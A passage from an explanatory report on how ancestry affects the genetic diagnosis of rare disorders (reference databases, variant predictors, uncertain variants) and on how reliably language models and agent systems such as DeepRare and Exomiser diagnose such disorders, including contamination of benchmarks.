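| Sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the cut-off in use | Conflicting at default or recommended cut-offs, and not reported by Hoffing and colleagues for ClinGen's |
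| The probability of harm at a given score | Not measured |

The first two rows come from Hoffing and colleagues, who averaged the results of REVEL, MutPred2 and AlphaMissense under ClinGen's cut-offs. Equal numbers of high-scoring variants suggest that people of African ancestry don't get many more strong false alarms, but they don't show that the right variants get the high scores.

The predictors may not be responsible for the apparently worse result in the second row. People of African ancestry had the most variants with no usable evidence, 34.9 per person, and Admixed Americans had the fewest, 22.3. These are about 22% and 25% of their rare missense variants, respectively. The predictors therefore did not leave a larger share of variants unresolved in people of African ancestry, who have more rare missense variants overall. For a patient, though, the number of unresolved variants may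 matter more than the share.

A predictor can have equal error rates in two ancestry groups even though the same score implies a different probability of harm in each. Suppose people of African and European ancestry have the same number of harmful rare missense variants in disease genes. If 4.41% of a European person's 94 rare missense variants in these genes are harmful, that is about four. The same number is 2.6% of an African person's 161. If a REVEL score of 0.80 had a likelihood ratio of 5.79 in both groups, it would mean a 21% probability of harm for the European person's variant and 13% for the African person's.

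A laboratory could make the probabilities more equal by requiring a higher score for African patients, but would then miss more of their harmful variants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2017 that this kind of conflict is unavoidable unless the groups have the same share of true cases or the predictor is perfect. Better frequency data would reduce the conflict, because laboratories could discard more of the harmless variants in African patients before using a predictor.

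The difference could affect a diagnosis. With Hodan's 7 points, the probability of harm is 96% if the prior is 4.41% and 92% if the prior is 2.6%. Both are high enough for "likely pathogenic". With 6 points, the minimum for that label, the probabilities would be 90% and 84%.

These calculations assume that the likelihood ratios are the same in every group, and this assumption most needs testing. Researchers could repeat ClinGen's calibration within each group, but the smaller groups may have too few labelled variants for its method. Dawood, Coyote-Maestas, Gallego Romero and colleagues (2024) propose prioritising multiplexed assays to reduce the gap in uncertain variants between ancestry groups and to give future predictors fairer training data.

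## Do patients of some ancestries get longer lists of suspect variants and fewer diagnoses?

Patients of some ancestries get longer lists of suspect variants, and patients of East African ancestry get the longest. It is less clear whether they also get fewer diagnoses. The largest British study to compare ancestry groups found no significant difference in diagnosis rates, but an earlier one found that patients of African ancestry had roughly half the odds of a diagnosis.

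Most of the evidence on list length comes from Tallman and colleagues, who analysed 29,405 probands in the 100,000 Genomes Project. About 80% were in the European ancestry group, and only 159 were in the East African group. The project's pipeline used fixed rules instead of a trained model, so it could not have learned bias from old labels. Any gap between groups had to come from the reference data, the gene panels or the patients themselves.

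The pipeline prioritised 56,642 variants for review, with a median of four per patient in the East African group and zero in the Ashkenazi Jewish group. These raw counts also depend on how many relatives took part, because relatives' DNA lets the pipeline discard many inherited variants. Both parents took part for 33.9% of European patients, 24.5% of East African patients and 17.8% of West African patients.

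Tallman and colleagues adjusted for this and for age, sex, related parents, affected relatives, type of disease and recruiting centre. East African patients still had 2.77 times as many prioritised variants as European patients (95% confidence interval 2.33 to 3.29). Ashkenazi patients had 0.75 times as many, and the other groups had between 1.29 and 1.79 times as many. The differences came mainly from inherited missense variants in genes for dominant disorders. The pipeline relies heavily on allele frequency to rule out such variants.

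Clinical scientists recorded 32 of the 955 variants prioritised for East African patients as diagnostic, a PPV of 3.4%. For Ashkenazi patients, they recorded 42 of 323 as diagnostic, a PPV of 13.0%. The PPV was lower for East African patients because they had more prioritised variants each (6.0 on average, compared with 1.3), not because they had fewer diagnostic variants (0.20 per patient, compared with 0.17).

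*Missing genetic diversity impacts variant prioritisation for rare disorders* (Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, counted the protein-altering variants in each patient that were missing from gnomAD. East African patients had an average of 161, compared with 46 for north-west European patients. Groups with more missing variants also had longer lists of candidates, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation is partly automatic, because a variant missing from gnomAD always passes a frequency filter based on it. Three predictors also rated a smaller share of the East African candidates as damaging, which suggests that many of the extra variants are harmless.

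### A variant that only looked rare

For one patient with intellectual disability and developmental delay, the pipeline prioritised a missense variant in the gene *CHAMP1*. Disorders linked to this gene begin early in life and are typically due to de novo variants. The variant was absent from version 2 of gnomAD, which the pipeline used, and the clinical team recorded it as a VUS. Version 4 includes it, but its highest frequency in any group, 3 of 6,084 Middle Eastern chromosomes (0.05%), is still below the pipeline's 0.1% cut-off for dominant disorders.

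Tallman and colleagues then looked for the variant in a UK panel that included 114 people of East African ancestry, and found it on 5 of their 228 chromosomes (2.2%). At that frequency, about 1 in 23 people of East African ancestry would carry it, far too many for a variant that causes a severe childhood disorder.

Five copies are strong evidence that the variant is more common than the 0.1% cut-off. If its true frequency were 0.1%, the panel would contain 0.228 copies on average, and the chance of seeing five or more would be about 4 in a million. The team's filter also allows for small samples by using a cautious estimate of the frequency instead of the observed one. If the filter uses the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, the usual choice, the estimate for this variant is about 0.9%, still nine times the cut-off.

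The same calculation could reclassify Hodan's variant. Suppose her father could not give a sample, so the variant had 3 points and remained a VUS. If an East African panel then showed that the variant was common, it would lose its point for rarity, and the laboratory could subtract 4 more points for strong evidence that it is harmless. The total of −2 would make it likely benign. Hodan still wouldn't have a diagnosis, but her doctors could stop considering the wrong gene.

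The UK panel came from the COVID-19 Genomics Study and included 33,724 unrelated people, whom the team divided into the same eight ancestry groups as the patients. Adding the panel's variant frequencies to the pipeline removed 1,777 variants, or 3.1% of the total, and kept all 5,262 prioritised variants that scientists had recorded as diagnostic.

| | East African | European |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 159 | 23,623 |
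| Prioritised variants | 955 | 40,368 |
| Variants that the UK panel removed | 232 (24.3%) | 522 (1.3%) |
| Variants per patient before | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Variants per patient after | 4.5 | 1.7 |

The filter appears safe, but only 32 of the diagnostic variants came from East African patients. It removed none of those 32, which is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 9%.

Version 4.1 of gnomAD has about 24 times as many people as the UK panel but no separate East African group, and it removed only about 6% of the East African patients' prioritised variants. For example, a variant might have a frequency of 2% in East Africans and be absent from everyone else. If East Africans made up 2% of gnomAD's African/African American group, the variant's frequency in that group would be 0.04%, so it would pass the filter. A larger database does help if its groups match the patients. For South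 Asian patients, who have their own group in gnomAD, version 4.1 removed 12.0% of prioritised variants and the UK panel removed 7.9%.

Even with the UK panel, the East African patients' PPV would rise only from 3.4% to 4.4%, less than half the 9.3% for the whole cohort. One reason is that 114 people are too few to reveal most moderately rare variants. With the one-sided limit, a variant must appear at least twice on the panel's 228 chromosomes before the filter treats it as too common for a dominant disorder. A variant with a true frequency of 1% has about a 67% chance of appearing that often, but one with a frequency of 0.3% has only about a 15% chance. A panel of 1,000 people would raise the chance of filtering out the 0.3% variant to about 55%.

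### Do longer lists lead to fewer diagnoses?

In the 100,000 Genomes Project study, 19.3% of patients received a full or partial diagnosis. The rate was 18.3% for European patients, 18.0% for West African patients and 29.0% for East Asian patients. After adjustment, Tallman and colleagues found no significant association between ancestry and the chance of a diagnosis (p = 0.165).

This result may be due to careful review by clinical scientists, who may spend more time on the longer lists and reject the extra variants. The UK panel gives some support for this explanation. If scientists had often mistaken common East African variants for causes of disease, some of the recorded diagnostic variants should have been too common in the panel, but none were.

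The study could also have missed a real gap, because some groups were small. If the true diagnosis rate were 18% for Europeans and 12% for East Africans, a simple comparison with 159 East African patients would miss the gap nearly half the time. The West African result is more informative. Of 679 patients, 122 were diagnosed, and the 95% confidence interval of 15% to 21% makes a very large deficit unlikely.

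The type of disease also affects the diagnosis rate much more than ancestry does. In the 2024 version, the statistical model explained 18.7% of the variation in who received a diagnosis, and the type of disease accounted for 14.5 percentage points of that. Many diseases had few non-European patients, so a gap between ancestries in one disease could easily not show up in the overall figure.

The pipeline's sensitivity was also similar across groups, between about 77% and 86%, but verification bias limits what this can show.

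In *Genomic Diagnosis of Rare Pediatric Disease in the United Kingdom and Ireland*, Wright, Campbell and colleagues (2023) analysed 13,449 patients, mostly children, in the Deciphering Developmental Disorders study. They found that patients of African ancestry had 0.51 times the odds of a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.78). For a patient who would otherwise have a 33% chance of a diagnosis, this means a chance of about 20%, with an interval of 13% to 28%.

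The gap came mainly from patients sequenced without both parents. This fits the explanation based on reference data, because without the parents' samples to show which variants are de novo, a laboratory depends much more on the frequency database. In the 2024 analysis of the 100,000 Genomes Project, patients sequenced alone had an average of 273 candidate variants before the gene panels were applied. Patients sequenced with both parents had 23 if anyone with the causal variant could be assumed to be ill.

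Wright and colleagues attribute the lower diagnosis rate partly to the lack of ancestry-matched controls and partly to fewer African patients being recruited with both parents. Recruiting fewer patients with both parents would lower the raw rate, but it explains the odds ratio of 0.51 less well, because the model already adjusted for whether both parents took part. The model also adjusted for the number of variants reported to doctors, which was higher for non-European patients, so the odds ratio may not capture the full effect of ancestry.

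The two British studies are hard to reconcile. If African ancestry also halved the odds of diagnosis in the 100,000 Genomes Project, the West African diagnosis rate there should have been about 10%, not 18%. The 18% is a raw rate, and West African patients were less often sequenced with both parents, which should have lowered it further. But Wright and colleagues studied only developmental disorders and began reporting variants in 2014, when frequency databases were much smaller. Chance could also account for part of the difference, given the wide interval in the earlier study.

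### Two Californian studies that found no difference

Mavura, Sahin-Hodoglugil and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic ancestry and diagnostic yield of exome sequencing in a diverse population*, studied 529 children and 316 fetuses with suspected genetic disorders. They estimated what proportion of each patient's ancestry came from each part of the world, instead of assigning each patient to one group. They found no significant association between any ancestry and the chance of a diagnosis.

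The study included too few patients with mostly African ancestry to show whether they are diagnosed less often. Of the 32 patients with more than 62.5% African ancestry, 5 (16%) received a diagnosis, compared with 185 of 765 (24%) patients with less than 12.5% African ancestry. The confidence interval for the smaller group's rate runs from 7% to 32%, so the data are compatible with a large gap or none.

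The type of disorder probably helped too. About 69% of the children and fetuses with a diagnosis had a dominant disorder, and most of the variants were de novo. These variants arise regardless of ancestry and are easy to detect in trios, which made up most of this cohort. Inherited variants were harder to interpret. Of the nine children with almost entirely Middle Eastern ancestry, seven had an inconclusive result, compared with 66 of the other 520 children (13%). Four of the seven had uncertain variants in recessive genes, a pattern Mavura and colleagues link to marriage between relatives.

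*No association between genetic ancestry and exome sequencing-based diagnosis of inborn errors* (Najera, Mavura and colleagues, 2026) examined recessive disorders in 845 newborns whom California's screening programme had identified as having metabolic disorders. The rate of diagnosis from exome sequencing did not differ significantly by ancestry. It was somewhat lower in newborns with more South Asian ancestry, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

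This was easier than diagnosing Hodan, because doctors already knew each baby's disorder. The researchers also counted rare protein-altering variants in the right gene even if no laboratory had classified them as pathogenic. Their result shows that exome sequencing finds the relevant variants about equally well in all groups, but not that laboratories would report them with equal confidence. Babies whose diagnosis relied only on previously classified variants had slightly more European ancestry than those whose diagnosis included an unclassified one. A laboratory that counted only previously classified variants could therefore miss more diagnoses in babies with less European ancestry.

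All these results also depend on which kinds of variant a study looks for. Tallman and colleagues left out structural variants, which are larger changes to the DNA. *Diagnostic discovery of structural variants causing foveal hypoplasia* (2026) describes one in *OCA2*, a gene whose variants can cause a recessive form of albinism. In the 100,000 Genomes Project, 24 people of African, Afro-Caribbean or mixed ancestry had this variant, compared with one person of European ancestry. Most carriers would not have albinism, but a pipeline that looks only for small variants could miss the cause in a patient of African ancestry who has the condition.

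### Variants of uncertain significance

Even if diagnosis rates are equal, people of non-European ancestry have more variants of uncertain significance (VUS). *Using multiplexed functional data to reduce variant classification inequities in underrepresented populations* (Dawood, Fayer and colleagues, 2024) compared about 207,000 people of non-European ancestry with about 214,000 people of European ancestry in All of Us and gnomAD. The non-European group had an average of 29.8 VUS per person across genes linked to disease, compared with 24.3 in the European group. The non-European group had fewer pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants, with 4.0 per person compared with 4.3.

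Most of these people were not patients with suspected rare diseases, so the figures don't show how many VUS would appear in a clinical report. Among patients in the 100,000 Genomes Project, Tallman and colleagues found higher odds of at least one recorded VUS in several non-European groups. But scientists did not have to record these variants, and some centres may have recorded them more often than others.

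Dawood and colleagues then tested whether functional assays could reduce the gap. They chose *BRCA1*, *TP53* and *PTEN*, three genes with large multiplexed assays and detailed rules from ClinGen's expert panels. A program applied the rules to each VUS, using the assay results as additional evidence.

| | Non-European ancestry | European ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| People | 206,975 | 213,663 |
| VUS before reclassification | 604 | 480 |
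| VUS per 100,000 people before | 292 | 225 |
| VUS after reclassification | 140 | 145 |
| VUS per 100,000 people after | 68 | 68 |

The gap disappeared because the program resolved a larger share of the VUS in the non-European group (77%) than in the European group (70%). Of the 464 variants reclassified with assay data in the non-European group, 459 became benign or likely benign and only 5 became likely pathogenic. The same approach would therefore shorten the lists of uncertain variants more than it would increase diagnoses. The three genes are also unusually well studied, and most genes for childhood disorders have no comparable assay.

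The researchers also removed each type of evidence in turn to see whether reclassified variants would become uncertain again. Without frequency evidence, 21.6% of reclassified variants in the European group became uncertain again, compared with 7.0% in the non-European group. The figures were 49.8% and 37.3% without predictor scores, and 64.9% and 63.9% without assays. Dawood and colleagues take the predictor result as a sign of bias. But removing a score can also make no difference because the other evidence is already strong enough, so this test can't show whether predictors are less accurate for non-European patients.

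### What a longer list costs

Longer lists burden laboratories mainly by taking more time to review. Scientists reviewed about 30 prioritised variants for every diagnostic one in East African patients, compared with about 11 in the whole cohort. If each review took half an hour, they would spend 15 hours per diagnostic variant instead of about five and a half. Tallman and colleagues did not measure review times, and an obviously irrelevant variant may take only a few minutes to reject. Still, a laboratory with a fixed budget has less time for each variant when the list is longer, so review may become a weaker safeguard.

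The UK panel would have removed 13 (29.5%) of the 44 VUS that scientists recorded for East African patients. If the laboratory reported those 13 variants to families, removing them might have spared the families follow-up tests or months of uncertainty.

*Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels* (2026) reports that a VUS from cancer testing can cause significant anxiety and occasionally leads to unnecessary surgery or more frequent screening, particularly when doctors without genetics training misunderstand the result. It cites earlier studies that found people of non-European ancestry may be 1.5 to 2 times as likely to receive a VUS on these tests.

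Laboratories can take years to reclassify a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). *Variant of Uncertain Significance Patterns among Patients with Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer* (2025) followed 3,980 patients. By March 2024, the laboratory had reclassified at least one VUS for 18.2% of Asian patients, 12.2% of Black patients and 6.7% of white patients. These are percentages of all patients in each group, so the Asian and Black figures may be higher partly because more of those patients had a VUS to begin with. For 30 of the 308 patients with a reclassified variant, the new result was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and any of them who were not recontacted could have missed useful screening.

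A variant that wrongly appears rare can also contribute to a wrong diagnosis, because absence from gnomAD counts as evidence that a variant is harmful. The 2024 version of the Tallman study gives an example in *MFN2*, a gene linked to the nerve disorder Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease. A variant found in an East African patient was missing from gnomAD but had a frequency above 3% in the UK's East African panel. Scientists had classified it as a VUS, so the patient did not receive a false diagnosis.

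### What newer reference panels have changed

Newer versions of gnomAD are larger but not always more detailed. gnomAD (2023) launched version 4 without the finer ancestry subgroups of earlier versions, and planned to add them later. The 2024 update to the African/African American group's frequencies helps to separate African from European ancestry. But gnomAD (2024) used one combined African reference group, so the update doesn't provide separate East and West African frequencies and could not have shown how common the *CHAMP1* variant is in East Africans.

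The All of Us genomes planned for gnomAD version 5 should improve coverage of many groups in the United States. They may help East African patients less, because most African Americans have mainly West African ancestry. In August 2026, users of the gnomAD forum were still discussing when version 5 would be released.

Some of the missing data may already exist. Tallman and colleagues suggest building larger ancestry-matched panels from UK Biobank, which has sequenced 490,640 genomes, and letting researchers combine results from several databases without moving the underlying data. In Africa, the AGenDA project has begun to collect genomes from populations that existing databases lack. The continent has about 2,000 ethnolinguistic groups, most of which have little or no genomic data (Ramsay and Choudhury, 2026, *Africa has the world's greatest genetic diversity yet it's missing from research*).

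Better allele frequency data won't resolve every uncertain variant. *Reclassification of BRCA1 variants of uncertain significance using ancestry-stratified allele frequencies* (2026) used Middle Eastern data to reassess variants in one cancer gene, and only 10 changed category. The researchers did not check the new classifications against patients' health. Frequency data are most useful for ruling out harmless variants that are common in some population. If a variant occurs in only one family, even a very large panel may contain no other copies, and the laboratory will need evidence from relatives or a functional assay.

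## How well do language models diagnose rare disorders, and can the tests be trusted?

Language models from 2024, working alone, diagnosed rare disorders less accurately than Exomiser, a program that matches a patient's signs and variants to known diseases. Newer models, and systems that give a model search tools and Exomiser's results, have scored much higher on other tests. But most of the test cases come from published reports that the models may have been trained on, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would do for a new patient like Hodan.

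In diagnosis, language models are used to extract HPO terms from doctors' notes and to rank possible diagnoses from HPO terms, free text, or text plus variants. Both uses could help a laboratory narrow a long list of suspect variants, because a patient's signs help indicate which gene is responsible.

### From a letter to a list of signs

Software extracts signs by finding words that refer to a symptom and matching each one to a standard term. *Applying artificial intelligence to rare diseases* describes a further step, working out whether the sign is present, absent or only suspected, and whether it belongs to the patient or a relative. If Hodan's letter said "no hearing loss" and mentioned a cousin's heart defect, software that only matched words would record two signs she doesn't have.

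Signs are harder to extract than disease names, because doctors often describe them in long or broken-up phrases. In *Exploring deep learning methods for recognizing rare diseases and their clinical manifestations*, BioBERT, an early language model trained on biomedical text, had an F1 score of 85.2% for rare diseases but only 57.2% for signs. F1 combines precision, the share of extracted terms that are right, with recall, the share of the right terms that the software extracts:

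F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a letter contains ten signs and the software lists twelve, eight of them correctly, precision is 67%, recall is 80% and F1 is 73%.

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer method that DeepRare uses. DeepRare prompts a language model twice, first to list the signs and then to refine their names. A second model compares the meaning of each phrase with every HPO term and picks the closest. If the cosine similarity between the two is below 0.8, DeepRare drops the phrase. This could remove an unusual sign, which may be the most informative one, so DeepRare also keeps the original text and consults it when ranking diagnoses.

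### How DeepRare reaches a diagnosis

DeepRare is an agent system, meaning that a language model decides which tools to run and combines their results. The *Nature* version of the study came out in February 2026. Given Hodan's letters and a file of her variants, DeepRare would work like this:

1. It converts the letters into HPO terms.
2. It searches the web, PubMed and rare disease databases for those terms, and looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 cases.
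3. It runs two older programs that suggest diseases from HPO terms, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, and asks a language model for its own suggestions. It then drafts a list of diagnoses.
4. It runs Exomiser on the variants and revises the list in light of the highest-ranked genes.
5. It looks up each disease on the list and checks whether the evidence fits. If it rules out all of them, it starts again with a wider search.
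6. It returns a ranked list of diagnoses, each with an explanation and links to sources.

Zhao and colleagues first tested DeepRare with HPO terms alone, on 5,426 cases from seven public datasets. It ranked the right diagnosis first 57.2% of the time on average, compared with 33.4% for the next best method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. DeepRare's rate ranged from 29% on hospital records from Boston to 78% on a set of 40 cases taken from research papers.

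DeepRare ranked the right diagnosis first in 64.4% of 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, while five doctors with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases averaged 54.6%. Spichak gives the 64% as DeepRare's score across nine datasets, but it comes from this comparison. The researchers started with 200 cases and dropped those that doctors judged to contain too little information. The doctors also worked from the extracted HPO terms, without seeing the patient or the full notes, so the comparison doesn't show that DeepRare would beat them in a clinic.

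Most of DeepRare's advantage over a plain language model comes from its tools. On five public datasets, GPT-4o was right 26.1% of the time on its own and 54.7% of the time when used within DeepRare. DeepSeek-V3 improved by a similar amount, from 27.0% to 56.9%.

When DeepRare missed the right diagnosis, it usually came close. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right diagnosis was not among its first five suggestions. In 41% of them, DeepRare had given the wrong weight to some signs, such as too much to a vague one. In another 38.5%, it had chosen a very similar-looking disorder, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome instead of *CTCF*-related disorder. A doctor would often need DNA evidence to tell such disorders apart.

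### What does DeepRare add to Exomiser?

The team then gave DeepRare both signs and exome data for patients at two Chinese hospitals, and compared it with Exomiser.

| Right diagnosis ranked first | Xinhua Hospital, 168 patients | Hunan Children's Hospital, 162 patients |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRare, signs only | 39.9% | 33.3% |
| Exomiser, signs and variants | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| DeepRare, signs and variants | 69.1% | 63.6% |

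DeepRare runs Exomiser as one of its steps, so the last two rows show how much the rest of the system adds to Exomiser's ranking. DeepRare correctly diagnosed 22 more patients than Exomiser at Xinhua and 9 more at Hunan. The gain at Hunan could be due to chance, depending on how many patients only DeepRare got right and how many only Exomiser got right. Those counts can't be worked out from the percentages.

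This is still a better test than the one on public cases. The patients came from hospital records, genetic tests had confirmed their diagnoses, and the team ran only local models on their data, without access to outside services. But the test included only patients with a confirmed diagnosis, so it doesn't show what DeepRare would suggest when sequencing gives no answer.

The abstract also reports that experts agreed with 95.4% of DeepRare's reasoning. But the ten doctors judged its references, counting one as accurate if it was reliable and relevant to DeepRare's conclusion. DeepRare's first suggestion is wrong in roughly four cases out of ten, so most of its wrong diagnoses probably came with references that met this standard. Good references are therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is right.

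### Exomiser against language models on 5,213 published cases

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) compared Exomiser, a traditional diagnostic tool, with seven language models that had no access to tools, and found that the models had not reached its diagnostic accuracy. The 5,213 cases came from 726 publications and covered 378 genetic diseases. Experts had coded each patient's signs as HPO terms, 16 per case on average. A program turned the codes into a short text giving the patient's sex, age and signs, including signs that doctors had looked for and not found. Neither Exomiser nor the models received any genetic variants.

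| Position of the right diagnosis | Exomiser | o1-preview, the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| In the first three | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| In the first ten | 58.5% | 36.8% |

The scoring is a strength of this study. People often disagree about whether a model's answer matches the correct one. In an earlier study of 80 difficult cases from a medical journal, two scorers agreed on only 66% of the scores. Reese and colleagues instead used software to match each answer to a standard list of diseases. The software accepted a disease's general name when the correct answer was a genetic subtype, since nobody could identify the subtype without DNA.

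Exomiser led in every group of cases, whether patients had few signs or many, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But the test may have favoured Exomiser in several ways. Some of the researchers helped to develop it. The cases consisted of coded terms, which Exomiser needs, rather than the free text that language models handle well. Exomiser also compares patients with profiles of known diseases, and if curators compiled some of those profiles from the same publications as the cases, it had an unfair advantage.

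The result is now mainly of historical interest because o1-preview dates from September 2024. It also understates Exomiser's accuracy, because Exomiser normally uses variant data. In a study cited by Reese and colleagues, Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 82.6% of 4,877 patients with a molecular diagnosis in the 100,000 Genomes Project.

### Scores depend heavily on the cases

RareBench, from 2024, was the first benchmark to test language models on both extracting signs and ranking diagnoses, according to *RareAgents* (2024). Its diagnostic part has 2,185 cases, about half of them public. The public ones come from research papers, from researchers' uploads to a database of metabolic diseases, and from an outpatient clinic in Hannover. GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first in 32.3% of the 2,185. (A 2026 screening study, *RareAlert*, gives the name RareBench to a different dataset.)

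*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies. Language models ranked the right diagnosis first 52.0% of the time on RareBench, but only 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, the collection that Reese and colleagues used. The review suggests that rarity explains part of the gap. About 53% of the diseases in Phenopacket Store affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29% in RareBench.

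The gap is also partly due to the systems tested. Two of the six RareBench results came from models with extra tools, while both Phenopacket Store results came from models without them. The four RareBench results without tools average about 44%, still twice the Phenopacket Store figure.

RareArena is much larger. Its developers used an automated pipeline to collect case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. One task has 49,760 cases of 4,597 diseases and gives the model only what doctors knew before the confirmatory tests. The other has 22,901 cases and gives the model all the information. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* calls RareArena the most developed large benchmark in the field and praises it for separating the two tasks. RareArena would not be a fair test of DeepRare, because DeepRare's case bank draws on case reports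 that the RareArena team processed.

In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's accuracy depends on the stage of diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 and ten other models on 8,567 cases. GPT-5 ranked the right diagnosis first 57.1% of the time with only the information from a first visit, and 81.0% of the time with laboratory and imaging results. RareLens, which combines the answers of several models, reached 65.5% and 88.4%. The task is easier at the later stage because doctors have already chosen and run the tests that point to the disease.

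GPT-5 scored far higher than the 2024 models, but it was tested on different cases, which may explain part of the gap. By late 2026, GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Its successors would probably score higher, but their training data may also include more of the published cases.

RareLens also screens patients for any rare disease at their first visit. It detects 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and correctly clears 93.5% of those without one. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have a rare disease, depends on how many of the patients screened have one. The PPV was 81.8% in a dataset where about 27% of patients had a rare disease. If 5% of a clinic's patients had one, which is closer to the share in the general population, the same error rates would give a PPV of 39%.

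### Poor results on hospital records

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) aimed for a test closer to ordinary hospital care. They used a language model to search for rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. The model found possible rare diseases in 223 patients. Four medical students checked these findings, and the team kept the 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed.

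The best of five models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked a correct disease first for 19.3% of patients and in its first ten suggestions for 35.2%. A version of Llama 3 adapted for medicine did worse, at 11.0% and 25.5%.

These low scores don't show how well the best language models would do, because the team tested only open-weight models, none of them from the strongest commercial developers. The task may also have been partly impossible. The software extracted an average of 128 signs per patient from the hospital notes, about ten times as many as in earlier benchmarks. Many of these probably had nothing to do with the rare disease, which may not have been the reason for the hospital stay. The labels are also weaker than those in the Chinese hospital data, because the students confirmed only that the notes recorded a rare disease, not that a genetic test had proved it.

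Even so, DeepRare's 29% came from a different selection of the same hospital's records, and it was well below DeepRare's average. Both results suggest that untidy records are much harder to diagnose from than published cases.

### Why published case reports make weak tests

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, which may include the case reports that evaluators later use to test it. It can then recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. This is called contamination, and it is the language model's version of variant-level circularity. If a model had memorised 20% of the test cases and could solve 30% of the others, its measured accuracy would be:

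0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%

For a new patient, its accuracy would be 30%.

A system that searches the web may find the original report during the test, even if it hasn't memorised it. A bank of similar cases carries the same risk. Zhao and colleagues removed identical matches between the test cases and DeepRare's case bank. But if two people code the same published patient slightly differently, the entries won't match, and the copy with the answer could remain in the bank.

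A published case report is easier to diagnose than a real case, even if no model was trained on it. Its authors already knew the diagnosis, so they stressed the signs that fit and left out irrelevant ones. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier study with 63 textbook-like descriptions, each listing two to five characteristic signs. Language models included the right diagnosis in their first ten suggestions for 81% to 89% of these descriptions, compared with 36.8% for the best model on the 5,213 published cases. The two studies used different diseases and models, but tidier descriptions probably explain much of the gap.

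DeepRare's largest public test dataset, with 2,283 of the 5,426 cases, came from Gene2Phenotype, a database that links genes to diseases. Many of these cases therefore probably describe disorders rather than individual patients.

A report can also reveal the diagnosis even after the name of the disease is removed. It may mention a gene, a drug used for only one disease, or an unusual test that a doctor would order only after suspecting the disease.

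A list of coded signs can also reveal the diagnosis. Papers about a disorder often include a table showing which of its typical signs each patient has. If a test case lists both the signs a patient has and those the patient lacks, together they may come close to describing the disorder. Many of Reese and colleagues' cases came from tables, and their prompts included the absent signs. In *MIMIC-RD*, the signs came from discharge summaries, which doctors may have written after they knew the diagnosis.

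These problems come on top of the fact that published patients tend to be unusually clear cases to begin with.

### How much do these problems inflate the scores?

Nguyen and colleagues judged 18 of the 19 results in their review to be at high risk of leakage between training and test data. This rating is based on each study's design and does not measure how much leakage raised its score.

The exception was MAC, a system in which several copies of GPT-4 discuss a case. Its developers tested it on 302 case reports published after 2022, and it ranked the right diagnosis first for 34.1%. Single models ranked the right diagnosis first for 16% to 20% of these reports, compared with 32% to 46% of cases on RareBench. The two sets have almost the same share of very rare diseases, so less contamination could explain the lower scores. But nearly every case in the newer set involves a different disease,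 while RareBench has several cases of many diseases, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to contamination.

The clearest measurement compares diseases that were in a model's training data with diseases that weren't. MINT, a small Llama model fine-tuned on patients with known diagnoses, was tested on outside patients. It was right 47.6% of the time for diseases in its training data and 7.0% of the time for other diseases. A model that simply looked up information got 13.8% on those other diseases, so fine-tuning may have made MINT worse at diagnosing them.

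*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) also found that fine-tuning improved accuracy on cases like those in the training data but often lowered it on patients from elsewhere, which suggests that the models had memorised links between particular diseases and symptoms.

It is fair to train a model on the diseases it will be tested on, since doctors study diseases too. But large models have been trained on text about far more diseases than MINT was, so MINT's 40-point gap shouldn't be applied to them. The result still shows that evaluators should test a fine-tuned model on diseases missing from its training data. Otherwise, a high score is little evidence that the model can diagnose disorders discovered after it was built.

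A direct test of contamination would compare a model's accuracy on cases published before its training data ends with its accuracy on cases published afterwards. The two sets would need similar diseases and equally detailed descriptions. If the model did much better on the older cases, it had probably memorised some of them. Published tests of this kind are hard to find for rare diseases.

Unpublished hospital cases are the next best check, and DeepRare's results on them are mixed. With signs alone, it was right for 39.9% and 33.3% of patients in two groups with exome data, compared with an average of 57.2% on public cases. But on a larger set of 975 patients from Xinhua Hospital, it was right 58% of the time. The patients with exome data may have been harder to diagnose. DeepRare's case bank also held 4,845 earlier records from Xinhua, which could have raised its score there without any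 contamination.

Testing on unsolved cases gives the strongest protection against memorisation, because their answers haven't been published. For example, memorised case reports can't explain the 18 diagnoses that o3 Deep Research helped doctors confirm. But that count doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because nobody knows how many causes it missed.

Evaluators can test a model's knowledge directly, without using case reports. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six models on the typical signs and genes of rare diseases. This method can cover many more diseases than case collections do. A model could pass this kind of test and still fail to recognise a disease in an untidy hospital record.

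### Ancestry, sex, language and country

Language models allow a test of bias that facial analysis does not, in which an evaluator changes one detail of a case and leaves everything else the same. For example, one version of Hodan's letter could state that her parents were born in Somalia, and the other that they were born in Sweden. If the model ranks the right diagnosis lower in the first version, and the evaluator has repeated the test enough times to rule out random variation, the change in wording must be the cause.

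This design also needs fewer cases than a comparison between two groups of patients, which is valuable when a disease is rare. In this invented example, a model sees both versions of 500 letters:

| | Right in the Somali version | Wrong in the Somali version |
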